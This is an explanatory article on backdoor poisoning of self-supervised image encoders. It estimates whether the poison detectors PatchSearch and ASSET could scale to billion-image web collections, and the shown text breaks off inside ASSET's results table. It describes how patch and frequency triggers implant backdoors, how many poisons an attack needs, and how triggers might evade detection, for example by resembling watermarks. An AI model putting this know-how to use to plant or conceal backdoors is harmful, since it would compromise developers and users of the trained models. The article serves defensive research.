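# Can poison detectors for self-supervised image training scale to billions of images?

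## What do poison detectors have to find, and in how many images?

Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself. For images, the result is usually an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other programs use the embedding to classify the picture, find similar ones or locate objects in it. Because the images need no labels, developers can train encoders on enormous collections of pictures from the web. But anyone can put pictures on the web, so an attacker can add altered ones so that the encoder learns a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The altered training images are called poisons, and a poison detector is a program that tries to find them.

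Researchers have tested several such detectors on datasets of around 100,000 images, but the largest encoders train on more than a billion. We can partly calculate whether the detectors would still work at that scale, but we first need to understand the attack.

### A patch on some photographs of dogs

The setting goes back to *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* by Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021). They used ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 classes from the ImageNet photo collection, with about 1,300 training photos per class. In one experiment they chose Rottweilers as the target category, the class that images with the trigger should end up in. The trigger was a small coloured square, 50 pixels a side, which they pasted at a random spot on half of the Rottweiler photos, about 650 in all. These photos still showed Rottweilers, so there was no wrong label to notice,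 and the training used no labels.

Next they trained an encoder on the whole dataset, including the poisons. They then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's embeddings, using only clean, labelled photos amounting to 1% of the dataset. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Finally, they pasted the same square onto the test photos.

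When the encoder was trained on poisoned data with BYOL, a common self-supervised method, the classifier mistook 966 triggered photos of other things for Rottweilers, compared with 32 when the encoder was trained on clean data. On photos without the trigger, the poisoned encoder did no worse than the clean one (62.5% correct against 60.0%), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. The attack's strength varied a lot with the target and the trigger. Across ten target-trigger pairs, the number of such errors with BYOL ranged from 289 for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks, out of a possible 4,950.

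BYOL and related methods make two random variants of each image, by cropping it and shifting its colours, and train the encoder to give both variants similar embeddings. Saha and colleagues hypothesised that the encoder learns to recognise the coloured square because it looks much the same in both variants, which makes it an easy way to match them. Since the square appears only in images of Rottweilers, its embedding would then end up close to theirs. They had some evidence for this. When they let the trigger appear in only one of the two variants, the average number of errors with MoCo v2, a related method, fell from 461 to 52. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for models that sort unlabelled images into groups, saying that a trigger that survives the random changes becomes a stable cue.

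Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, put the idea into a formula. Let f(x) be the embedding of a clean image from the target category and f(r) that of the trigger. Suppose the triggered image's embedding is a mixture of the two, (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), with α between 0 and 1. Training pushes up the similarity between two variants of the triggered image, which multiplies out to

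(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α)[f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)],

where ⁺ marks the second variant. The first term aligns the clean image with itself and the second does the same for the trigger. The last one grows when the trigger and the target category move towards each other, so the ordinary training objective builds the backdoor without any help from a label. (Real encoders mix embeddings in this way only approximately.)

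If a trigger has to survive the random changes, a pasted square is not the best choice, because a crop can cut it off. CTRL, an attack designed by Li and colleagues, changes the whole picture instead of adding a patch, and people hardly see the change. It separates the picture's brightness from its colour, rewrites the colour part as a sum of waves of different frequencies, strengthens a few of those frequencies and converts everything back. With 1% of ImageNet-100 poisoned, CTRL sent between 20% and 39% of triggered test images to the target category, depending on the training method, compared with 5.5% to 10% for a pasted patch.

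That comparison probably overstates CTRL's advantage over the patch. Li and colleagues shrank the photos to 64 pixels a side and doubled the strength of CTRL's trigger at test time. In the earlier experiments with BYOL, on larger photos and with half as many poisons, the patch averaged 1,442 errors out of 4,950, or 29%. Still, a detector that looks for a suspicious square will find nothing in a CTRL poison, and a defender can't know in advance which kind of trigger to expect.

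The attack also works less well on some training methods. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, the patch had little effect on Jigsaw and RotNet, two older methods that don't compare variants of a picture, but these methods also produced far less accurate encoders. With the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, the errors on triggered photos rose only from 13 to 82. For this method, however, the researchers adjusted the whole network on clean labelled photos after training instead of just adding a classifier, which may have removed part of the backdoor.

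### What the defender knows, and how to keep score

The attacker in these experiments controls only some pictures on public websites, not the training code or the choice of network. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the detector PatchSearch in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. They assume that the defender has no labels or trusted images and doesn't know the trigger or the target category.

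Trusted images make a backdoor easier to remove. Saha and colleagues removed most of one by training a second network to imitate the poisoned network on clean photos only. This cut the errors from 1,683 to 38, but it needed a quarter of ImageNet-100 to be guaranteed clean, and accuracy on normal photos fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. Nobody has that share of a web-scale dataset guaranteed clean, which is a good reason to look for the poisons themselves.

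Two numbers describe how much there is to find. The poison count is the number of poisons in the dataset, and the poison rate is that count divided by the size of the dataset. For the Rottweilers they were about 650 and 0.5%. Four more numbers describe how the search, or the attack, turned out:

- Recall is the share of poisons that the detector flags. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, list it under its other name, the true positive rate.
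- The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that really are poisons.
- The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target category. It measures the attack, and a defence has worked if the rate drops back to the level of a clean encoder.

In an invented example, a detector searches 127,000 images, 650 of them poisons, and flags 1,000, of which 600 are poisons. Its recall is 600/650, or 92%, and its precision is 600/1,000, or 60%. It wrongly flags 400 of the 126,350 clean images, so its false positive rate is about 0.3%. Even with that low rate, 40% of the flagged images are clean, because clean images outnumber poisons by almost 200 to one.

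Tejankar and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by dividing the errors by 4,950, the number of photos in the ImageNet-100 test set that don't belong to the target category (5,000 minus 50). By that measure, the Rottweiler attack on BYOL succeeded 19.5% of the time (966/4,950). The clean encoder made 32 errors, or 0.6%, so a defence shouldn't be expected to reduce the rate all the way to zero.

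### From the web to the training set

ImageNet-100 has about 127,000 training images and somebody chose and labelled every one. The collections behind the big encoders come about differently. A good example is DINOv2, an encoder from Meta, whose data Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, describe in detail. The work went in this order:

1. Collection. The team took image links from a public archive of crawled web pages, dropped unsafe or restricted addresses and downloaded the rest. They removed exact or nearly exact copies with a simple hash, filtered out pornographic material and blurred faces. This left 1.2 billion images (1.3 billion according to the paper's appendix).
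2. Deduplication. A copy-detection network computed an embedding for every image. The team linked images with very similar embeddings and kept one from each linked group, which brought the pool to 1.1 billion. Removing everything close to the images of their test sets left 744 million.
3. Sampling. Another encoder compared the pool with well-known labelled datasets, and the team kept the web images nearest to those. The final collection, which includes some of the labelled datasets as they are, has 142,109,386 images.
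4. Training.

The steps between downloading images and training on them are called curation. None of the curation steps in DINOv2's pipeline is designed to detect poisons. The sampling may even favour a careful attacker, because the team retrieved 32 similar web images for each photo in the main ImageNet training set. Rottweilers are an ImageNet class, so a poisoned Rottweiler photo would be similar to some of the photos used for retrieval.

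In *DINOv3*, the successor to DINOv2, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts, which had already gone through the platform's content moderation. They grouped the images by their DINOv2 embeddings into five levels of clusters, from 200 million small ones to 25,000 large ones, and drew a balanced sample of 1.689 billion images. They then added some public datasets and images retrieved as in DINOv2. They describe no separate deduplication stage, so the order above is typical but not universal.

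The curated DINOv2 collection is about 1,100 times the size of ImageNet-100, the curated DINOv3 collection about 13,000 times, and the raw Instagram pool about 134,000 times. A detector that runs after sampling has only about a tenth as many images to check (1.689 billion instead of 17 billion), but by then the developers have already used the unchecked pool to build their clusters.

Collections from 2026 are, if anything, smaller. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes 161 million images picked from a pool of 2 billion, and *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) describes about 145 million images plus 24 million videos. Developers who curate heavily seem to settle for 100 to 200 million images, while those who want to curate less use more. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) used 2 billion web images without their captions. In *In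 Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) also collected 2 billion for their encoder, Pixio, sampling images by how hard they were to reconstruct and filtering out text-heavy ones. Pixio is a masked autoencoder, a type of model that the patch attack barely affected at small scale, but that resistance may not hold with 2 billion lightly filtered images and an attacker who knows the method.

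Captioned collections are larger still. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) uses up to 100 billion captioned images. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) compare DINOv2's pipeline with two that gather captioned images, LAION (5.85 billion pairs) and DataComp (12.8 billion candidates), and warn that all three depend on unvetted web data. They evaluated their poison detector on 176,200 images.

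It is less clear how many poisons an attacker would need in a collection of this size. A 0.5% poison rate in DINOv3's curated set would take more than 8 million poisons (0.005 × 1.689 billion), which seems more than most people could manage. In Saha and colleagues' tests, the patch attack barely worked at a rate of 0.05%. But they suspected that a few hundred poisons of one category might be enough in a much larger dataset, and 650 poisons among 1.689 billion images would be one in 2.6 million.

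### The cost of looking at every image once

Almost every detector has to run images through a network, often many times. We can compare detectors by counting passes, where one pass means running every image in the dataset through a network once. We can use ViT-B, the "base" size of the vision transformer, as the standard network. It has 86 million parameters, according to Siméoni and colleagues.

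A ViT-B divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 squares, and adds one summary position, for 197 positions in total. Each of the model's 86 million parameters requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per position, which comes to 2 × 86 million × 197, or about 34 billion operations. Comparing the positions with one another adds 4 × 197² × 768 operations in each of 12 layers (768 is the network's width), or about 1.4 billion. The total is about 35 billion operations per image. Some authors count a multiplication and its addition as one operation and get half that.

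For a billion images this makes 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. If one graphics processor sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the pass takes 350,000 seconds, or 97 hours: call it 100 GPU-hours per billion images. The speed is an assumption, and a badly organised job could easily run several times slower. The same assumption gives these estimates for the collections above:

| Collection | Images | One ViT-B pass (estimate) |
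|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 127,000 | 44 seconds on one GPU |
| DINOv2, curated | 142 million | 14 GPU-hours |
| DINOv2, raw | 1.2 billion | 117 GPU-hours |
| DINOv3, curated | 1.689 billion | 164 GPU-hours |
| DINOv3, raw | 17 billion | 1,650 GPU-hours |

The estimate above is compatible with the processing time that Oquab and colleagues report for their whole job, which was less than two days on 160 V100 graphics processors, or at most 7,680 GPU-hours. For the sampling stage they used a ViT-H, which has 631 million parameters, about 7.3 times as many as a ViT-B. By the estimate, one pass of it over 1.2 billion images would take about 850 GPU-hours (1.2 × 7.3 × 97). The reported maximum is nine times higher, but it also covers the copy-detection network, the search for neighbours and the clustering, all on an older generation of hardware. The estimate also leaves out downloading, storing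 and decoding the images.

Running a model over billions of images is now routine. To choose 200 million training images for *SigLino* (2025), an encoder trained to imitate several others, the developers ran a ViT-B over 2.3 billion images and clustered the resulting embeddings on 12 machines with A100 processors. A detector that needed one such pass, or could reuse the embeddings from curation, would add little to the compute used by such a project.

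Compute becomes a problem when a detector needs a bigger network or many passes over each image. The largest DINOv3 encoder has 6.7 billion parameters, and one pass of it over a billion images would take about 7,400 GPU-hours by the same arithmetic. Running each image through even a ViT-B a thousand times, with something different pasted on it each time, would take 100,000 GPU-hours per billion images. On ImageNet-100, those thousand passes would take one GPU about 12 hours.

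## Can PatchSearch's clustering and search run on a billion images?

PatchSearch tests a suspicious patch by pasting it on 1,000 other images and running them all through an encoder. Doing this for a patch from every one of a billion images would take the 100,000 GPU-hours estimated above. Tejankar and colleagues avoid most of that computation by sorting the images into groups and scoring only about 6% of the images. The GPU-hours needed for a billion images therefore depend mainly on whether 6% is still the right share to score.

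The full defence has three stages. First, the defender trains an encoder, called the detection model, on the suspect data so that a detector can analyse its embeddings or behaviour. PatchSearch then uses this model to find poisoned images, and the defender trains a new encoder on the remaining images. The detection model has to learn the backdoor, because PatchSearch finds the trigger by its effect on the model.

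### How PatchSearch finds a trigger

PatchSearch first computes an embedding for every image and groups the embeddings with k-means. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. With the default 1,000 clusters, an ImageNet-100 cluster holds 127 images on average. A backdoored encoder gives similar embeddings to images that contain the trigger, so the poisoned images tend to end up in the same few clusters.

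PatchSearch also uses the cluster centres as a classifier. It measures the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and every centre, and assigns the image to the most similar one. The clusters have no names, but they can serve as classes for Grad-CAM, a method that calculates how much each region of an image contributes to its score for a class. If a Rottweiler photo with the coloured square sits in a cluster full of such photos, Grad-CAM should highlight the square, since that is what the photos have in common. PatchSearch cuts out the 60-by-60-pixel patch with the highest Grad-CAM values and treats it as a candidate trigger.

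PatchSearch keeps a set of 1,000 test images, which don't all have to be clean. They are chosen from the images closest to their cluster centres because these are the hardest to move to another cluster. PatchSearch then pastes the candidate patch on each one, runs the result through the detection model and counts how many images move to the cluster that the patch came from. That count is the poison score of the image the patch was cut from. The real trigger should move many images, far more than a patch showing a dog's ear would.

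The search decides which images to score. In each round, PatchSearch scores two random images from every remaining cluster, gives the cluster the higher of the two scores and discards the lowest-scoring 25% of clusters. It repeats this until none are left. A cluster full of poisons should survive for many rounds, so more of its images get scored.

Scores alone don't filter well enough, because when Tejankar and colleagues ranked the whole dataset by score, precision was low at high recall for some targets. PatchSearch therefore uses the 20 top-ranked patches to train a small network, the poison classifier. Its negative examples are ordinary images from the dataset, and its positive examples are the same images with one of the 20 patches pasted at a random spot. Some of the "ordinary" images are poisons, so PatchSearch leaves the highest-scoring 10% out of the training and stops early, before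 the network can memorise the wrong labels. It trains five of these networks, averages their predictions and removes every image they flag.

The last step matters for scaling because the search only has to put a few good examples at the top of the list, rather than find all 650 poisons. The classifier then looks for the rest.

### The results on ImageNet-100

Tejankar and colleagues tested ten pairs of target category and trigger with two kinds of detection model. One was a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained with BYOL. The other was a ViT-B trained with MoCo-v3, which, like BYOL, compares two variants of each image.

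| Detection model | Poison rate | Poisons among the top 20 | Recall | Precision | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 0.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 1,115 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 0.5% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 1.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 |

Removing these images almost eliminated the backdoor. For the ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate, the attack success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for an encoder trained on clean data. Accuracy on test photos with the trigger rose from 46.9% to 64.5%, compared with 64.6% for the clean encoder. At a 1% poison rate, the attack success rate fell from 51.2% to 1.5%.

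PatchSearch also worked when the target category wasn't in ImageNet-100. The team pasted the trigger on 700 photos of one dish, such as steak or deviled eggs, from a food dataset and added them to the training images. The backdoored encoders classified an average of 3,127 of 5,000 triggered food photos as the wrong dish, and PatchSearch reduced this to 32. Recall was 99.7% and precision 54.8%. A web attack would probably look more like this, with the attacker adding a batch of pictures that all carry the trigger.

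Many of the removed images were clean. In the second row of the table, about 642 of the 1,567 removed images were poisons (98.8% of 650). The other 925 or so were clean, which is 0.7% of all the clean images. The same calculation gives 0.4% for the first row and 0.9% for the third. Losing such a small share barely affects an encoder, though 0.7% of a billion images would be seven million.

On a dataset with no poisons, PatchSearch removed more images, about 6,000 or 5% of the total. This lowered accuracy on photos with the trigger pasted on them only slightly, from 64.6% to 63.2%. PatchSearch always trains a classifier on the 20 top-ranked patches, even if they show ordinary things. So if the search missed the poisons in a billion images, PatchSearch would still flag many images as poisons, perhaps 50 million at the same 5% rate.

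The search failed in one case, a ResNet-18 trained by MoCo v2, where poisons made up only 52.5% of the top 20. The attack succeeded 14.2% of the time on this model. The researchers fixed the problem by searching with the ViT-B and training the ResNet-18 on the filtered dataset. An attack can evidently do harm and still be too weak for a reliable search with the same kind of model.

### How many images does the search have to score?

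Let l be the number of clusters, s the number of images that PatchSearch scores per cluster in each round, and r the fraction of clusters that it discards after each round. The first round scores s × l images, the second s × l × (1 − r), and so on. The sum is

s × l × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = s × l / r.

With the default settings, this comes to 2 × 1,000 / 0.25 = 8,000 images, or 6.3% of ImageNet-100, close to the 6.4% that Tejankar and colleagues report. The formula overestimates the share only when the surviving clusters run out of images. With ten images per cluster and r = 0.1, for example, it gives 79% of the dataset, but they report 59.3%.

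Each scored image takes 1,000 runs through the detection model, so the search needs 8 million runs, equivalent to 63 passes over the 127,000 images in ImageNet-100. At an estimated 44 seconds per ViT-B pass, this would take about 46 minutes on one GPU. The measured time was 1.5 hours on four RTX 3090 cards, or 6 GPU-hours, about eight times as long. An RTX 3090 is slower than the processor assumed in the estimate, and the research code may not have been written for speed. Scaling the calculated and measured times to a billion images gives an optimistic and a cautious estimate.

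The formula s × l / r does not include the dataset's size, so if the defender keeps 1,000 clusters, the search scores 8,000 images and takes 6 GPU-hours whether the dataset has 100,000 images or a billion.

But the search would almost certainly find no poisons. A cluster would hold a million images on average. Even if all 650 poisons were in the same cluster, the chance of finding at least one in a round's two draws would be 1 − (1 − 650/1,000,000)², or 0.13%. Without one, the cluster would have no advantage over the others and would probably be removed after a few rounds. Even if it survived for all 24 or so rounds, the chance of finding a poison in 48 draws would be only about 3%.

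The alternative is to keep the clusters small, at 127 images each. A billion images then make 7.9 million clusters, and the search scores 2 × 7.9 million / 0.25 = 63 million images. Scoring each one takes 1,000 runs, so the total is again 63 passes, now over a billion images. At an optimistic 97 GPU-hours per pass, that would take about 6,100 GPU-hours. Scaling up the measured time of 6 hours for 126,000 images gives about 48,000 GPU-hours on the RTX 3090.

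In general, the number of passes is 1,000 × s / (r × m), where m is the average cluster size. The table below applies this formula to a billion images with 650 poisons. The poisons fill about five clusters in the first row and are all in one cluster in the other rows.

| Images per cluster | Clusters | Images scored | Passes | GPU-hours at the measured speed | Chance that two draws find a poison |
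|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 7.9 million | 63 million | 63 | 48,000 | near 100% |
| 1,270 | 790,000 | 6.3 million | 6.3 | 4,800 | 76% |
| 8,000 | 125,000 | 1 million | 1 | 760 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 0.08 | 60 | 1.3% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.008 | 6 | 0.13% |

One experiment provides evidence against the second row, which otherwise looks like a good compromise. Tejankar and colleagues ran the search on ImageNet-100 with only 100 clusters, or 1,270 images per cluster, and ambulances as the target category. When they scored two images per cluster, none of the top 20 were poisons at any of the six pruning rates they tried, which is much worse than the 76% in the table would suggest. The poisons may have been spread over several clusters, or the trigger may have had less effect on clusters with so many clean images.

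Coarse clusters sometimes worked. At the default pruning rate of 25%, scoring ten images per cluster filled the top 20 with poisons, but scoring eight found none. Such jumps suggest luck played a big part, and the experiment covered only one target category. The researchers' rule of thumb is to score more than 6% of the training set. For a billion images, that is more than 60 million, close to the first row of the table.

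Some savings look realistic. In tests with two target categories, 316 test images worked as well as 1,000, which would cut 63 passes to 20. Using only 100 test images lowered the share of poisons in the top 20 from 80% to 60% for ambulances and made no difference for Rottweilers. Faster pruning was less successful. When the search discarded 90% of the clusters per round instead of 25%, it scored fewer than a third as many images, but the share of poisons in the top 20 fell from 80% to 20% for ambulances.

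Even with better settings, a search that draws images at random must draw enough to include some poisons. To get ten of 650 poisons from a billion images, it must score about 15 million images (10/650 of the total), which is 15 passes with 1,000 test images. With only 65 poisons, it would take 150 passes. The search can use clusters to focus later rounds on promising images, but the first round has no scores to guide it.

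The search takes even more computation if the defender doesn't know the trigger's size. PatchSearch works best when its candidate patch is about as large as the trigger, which was 50 pixels wide in most of the tests. Tejankar and colleagues propose trying several sizes and keeping the one whose scores vary most relative to their average. This picked the best size in their tests and helped them find triggers of 75 and 100 pixels. But each size needs its own search, so trying five sizes would take 315 passes over a billion images instead of 63.

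The researchers consider PatchSearch's compute needs relatively small because it took 1.5 hours, while training the ViT-B took about 16. But that training went through the dataset 200 times. If an encoder for a billion images saw each image only a few times, a search of 63 passes could take as much compute as the training.

### Is the clustering an obstacle?

K-means adds almost no compute with 1,000 clusters but much more with 7.9 million, because it compares every image with every centre to find the nearest one. A ViT-B embedding has 768 numbers, so these comparisons take about 2 × 768 × 7.9 million, or 12 billion, operations per image in each round. That is a third of the 35 billion operations needed to run the image through the ViT-B. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, one round of k-means over a billion images would take about 34 GPU-hours, and 20 rounds about 670.

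Scaling up a measured run gives a similar figure. *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (2017), the paper behind the search library FAISS, describes an exact k-means run that sorted 100 million embeddings of 128 numbers each into 85,000 clusters in 52 minutes on four graphics cards, or 3.5 GPU-hours. The billion-image job has 10 times as many embeddings, 93 times as many clusters and 6 times as many numbers per embedding, so it needs about 5,600 times as much work. That would take 19,000 GPU-hours on those cards, which date from 2015 and peak at roughly 6.5 × 10¹² operations per second. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, it would take around 1,250 GPU-hours. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, and both are well below the GPU time the search would need.

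Developers have already clustered image collections of this size, though to choose a balanced set of training images rather than to find poisoned ones. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) sorted 743 million web images into 10 million clusters of about 70 images each. They describe this first level of their clustering as computationally heavy, but they also made a version with 20 million clusters. Siméoni and colleagues grouped 17 billion Instagram images into 200 million small clusters, with an average of 85 images each.

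*SigLino* used a shortcut that would suit PatchSearch too. It learned 20 million centres from a random sample of a billion images, then assigned the other 1.3 billion images to their nearest centres, for an average of 115 images per cluster. All three averages are below the 127 images per cluster that PatchSearch had on ImageNet-100, so k-means can produce small enough clusters at this scale.

Some curation pipelines cluster more coarsely. Oquab and colleagues used only 100,000 clusters for their pool of web images, or more than 7,000 images per cluster. A defender who started from clusters that large would be close to the case in the third row of the table above.

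The defender also can't reuse the clusters from curation, even if they are small enough. Curators compute their embeddings with an encoder they already have and trust. Vo and colleagues, for example, used one trained on ImageNet, and got a worse dataset when they tried one trained on the raw web images. PatchSearch needs embeddings from a model that has learned the backdoor, because an encoder trained without the trigger has not learned to separate pictures of Rottweilers with a coloured square from other pictures of Rottweilers. The defender therefore has to run the backdoored model over the images and cluster the new embeddings.

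The large number of clusters also adds computation that is negligible on ImageNet-100. Each time PatchSearch pastes a patch on a test image, it has to find the cluster the result belongs to, and comparing the result with 7.9 million centres takes another 12 billion operations. For 63 billion pasted images, that adds about 2,100 GPU-hours. The five poison classifiers are small, and running all of them on an image takes about a quarter of the computation of a ViT-B pass.

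| Step, for a billion images | GPU-hours (optimistic estimate) |
|---|---|
| Computing the embeddings | 97 |
| k-means with 7.9 million clusters, 20 rounds | 670 |
| Running the pasted images through the detection model | 6,100 |
| Comparing their embeddings with the cluster centres | 2,100 |
| Running the poison classifiers on all images | 25 |
| Total | about 9,000 |

With 100 GPUs, 9,000 GPU-hours of work would take less than four days. The cautious estimate of 48,000 GPU-hours would take 20 days, not counting the extra clustering work. Neither figure includes the detection model. Either would be a serious expense for a university group, but an organisation that can train on a billion images could probably afford it.

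Storage is a smaller problem. At two bytes per number, a billion embeddings take up 1.5 terabytes, while the images would need 100 terabytes at 100 kilobytes each. Compression can shrink the embeddings further. FAISS has compressed a billion image embeddings to about 20 gigabytes and still searched them, though less accurately.

Clustering becomes an obstacle for even larger collections, because the numbers of images and clusters both grow. For the 17 billion raw Instagram images, each round of exact k-means would need 17 × 17 = 289 times as much work as for a billion, or about 9,700 GPU-hours. Twenty rounds would take 194,000 GPU-hours, more than the 63 passes of the search (about 104,000). The defender would need an approximate method that compares each image with only a few likely centres. FAISS can do this kind of search, and in the 2017 experiments it found approximate nearest neighbours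 for each of a billion embeddings in 6 to 12 hours on four GPUs, depending on the accuracy.

### Would the poisons still form a cluster?

All of this assumes that a few hundred poisons still cluster together among a billion other images. They did on small datasets. When Tejankar and colleagues tested CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, removing the 10% of clusters with the highest scores removed every poison, without the poison classifier. Nobody appears to have measured this on a billion images, so we can only reason from how k-means works.

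K-means divides common kinds of image into many clusters and merges rare kinds, because this reduces the total distance between the images and their cluster centres. Vo and colleagues found that 300 of the 10,000 clusters in their web collection showed websites. They also cite a theoretical result that, in large datasets, the density of the centres is proportional to p raised to the power d/(d + 2), where p is the density of the images and d is the number of dimensions. For embeddings of 768 numbers, the exponent is 768/770, or 0.997, so the number of clusters for each kind of image is almost exactly proportional to the number of images of that kind.

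A tight group of 650 poisons should therefore get about five of the 7.9 million clusters (650/127). With 100,000 clusters for a billion images, the group would be only 6.5% of the size of an average cluster, and k-means would almost certainly merge it with other images. Small attacks have the same problem even at the finest setting considered here, where 50 poisons would make up less than half of an average cluster.

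Whether the poisons form a tight group depends on the detection model. In the ImageNet-100 tests, at least half of the target category's photos carried the trigger, so the encoder had ample opportunity to learn it. A billion web images could include many thousands of clean Rottweilers, and the encoder might treat the trigger as an unimportant detail. The poisons would then be scattered across ordinary Rottweiler clusters. Zhou and colleagues describe something like this in their clustering models, where images with the trigger end up in clusters of normal content. Their models use very few groups, though, so this is weak evidence of what would happen with millions.

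If the detection model doesn't learn the trigger, the final encoder may not learn it either, in which case there would be no backdoor. But the final encoder might be larger or train for longer, so it could learn a trigger that the detection model missed. The MoCo v2 result also shows that the search can fail under conditions in which an attack still works.

Very small clusters could make PatchSearch miss a trigger even if the model learns the backdoor well. PatchSearch counts a test image only if pasting the patch moves it to the cluster the patch came from. A billion images could include hundreds of Rottweiler clusters, for different poses or backgrounds. A trigger might reliably move test images to Rottweilers but spread them over so many of those clusters that none gets a high count. A possible remedy is to search in small clusters but count moves between larger ones, which a clustering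 with several levels would make easy. This is a guess, and it would take an experiment to check whether the problem occurs.

Harmless patterns that score higher than the trigger may be a bigger problem. The web is full of logos, watermarks and screen layouts that repeat across many pictures, and some of them probably have their own clusters. Pasting a familiar watermark on a photo could move the photo to the watermark's cluster, just as pasting the trigger would move it to the trigger's cluster. ImageNet-100 has fewer such patterns because it consists of selected photos of 100 kinds of things. PatchSearch trains its classifier on the top 20 patches regardless of dataset size, so 20 watermarks with higher scores than the trigger would be enough to keep the trigger out of the top 20.

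A defender could respond by examining the top few thousand patches, grouping those that look alike and training a separate classifier for each group. People could check the groups by eye, since a patch that appears in otherwise unrelated high-scoring images is easy to recognise. An attacker could then make the trigger look like a watermark.

### Triggers that are not patches

PatchSearch has a limitation that more computing power won't fix. Tejankar and colleagues state that it assumes a patch-based trigger smaller than the objects of interest. PatchSearch still cut the errors from 1,997 to 42 when they pasted the trigger five times on each poisoned image, covering about a quarter of it. But each copy was a complete trigger, and PatchSearch needed to find only one.

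CTRL's frequency trigger, by contrast, covers the whole image. Grad-CAM can still highlight some region, and PatchSearch will cut out a patch there, but the patch contains only a small part of the frequency pattern. A 60-by-60 patch also covers only 7% of a 224-by-224-pixel test image. Most test images would probably stay in their clusters after the patch is pasted on, so the poisoned image would get a low score.

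The clustering step might still help against such an attack, because it doesn't depend on the trigger's shape. If CTRL poisons formed their own clusters, a defender could try to transfer one image's frequency pattern to the test images instead of pasting a patch. But the defender would have to guess the type of trigger in advance and run another search for every guess.

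## What would it cost to score every image with ASSET or a later detector?

PatchSearch can only find a trigger that it can cut out and paste on another image. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of the same name that makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, so it can also look for CTRL's frequency pattern. However, the defender has to supply a base set of clean images, normally 1,000 unlabeled images in the paper.

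### How ASSET separates poisons from clean images

ASSET trains a scoring network by alternating two steps. One step lowers a loss on a batch of base images, and the next raises the same loss on a batch of suspect images. Clean suspect images resemble the base images, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned images contain a trigger that nothing in the base set resembles, so their loss mostly goes up.

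The loss is the variance of the scoring network's outputs. If the network outputs k numbers f₁, …, fₖ for an image, with average f̄, the loss is

L = (1/k) × [(f₁ − f̄)² + … + (fₖ − f̄)²].

Outputs of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0, while outputs of 6, 0 and 0 give (16 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8. After training, a clean image should have nearly equal outputs and a poison very unequal ones. The defender has to choose k without knowing how many kinds of image the dataset contains. In a test on CIFAR-10 with values of k from 5 to 1,000, recall stayed between 92.6% and 97.4%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.02% to 2.81%.

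This simple version fails when poisons are rare, because a batch of suspect images is then almost entirely clean and the second step mainly raises the loss on clean images. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it found only 39% of the poisons and flagged 37% of the clean images. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that picks out the most suspicious images in each batch:

1. It runs the suspect batch and a base batch through the detection model, which has learned the backdoor.
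2. It trains a tiny network on the results to output 0 for base images and 1 for suspect images. Clean suspect images look like base images, so the tiny network can't be confident about them. It can be confident about poisons.
3. It keeps the suspect images whose outputs are unusually high for the batch. The cut-off adapts to each batch, since some batches contain more poisons than others.
4. The scoring network then raises its loss on these images only.

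With the inner loop, recall in the same test rose from 39% to 99.5%.

Finally, ASSET computes the loss of every suspect image. It sets aside the half of the images with the highest losses, on the assumption that fewer than half are poisons, and fits a normal curve to the remaining losses. It then flags every image whose loss is so high that the curve's density there is below 10⁻⁶. The defender doesn't need to know the poison rate for this step.

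### Results on ImageNet-100

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on ImageNet-100 with the ViT-Small vision transformer, four training methods and three triggers. Each cell gives the recall, then the false positive rate.

| Trigger and poison rate | SimCLR | MoCo v3 | BYOL | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 0.5% | 95.7%, 0.17% | 92.5%, 0.21% | 90.5%, 0.15% | 97.8%, 0.17% |
| Coloured square, 0.5% | 92.9%, 0.20% | 90.3%, 0.23% | 88.6%, 0.18% | 94.2%, 0.27% |
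| CTRL, 1% | 92.9%, 0.34% | 91.4%, 0.10% | 97.4%, 0.21% | 98.8%, 0.17% |

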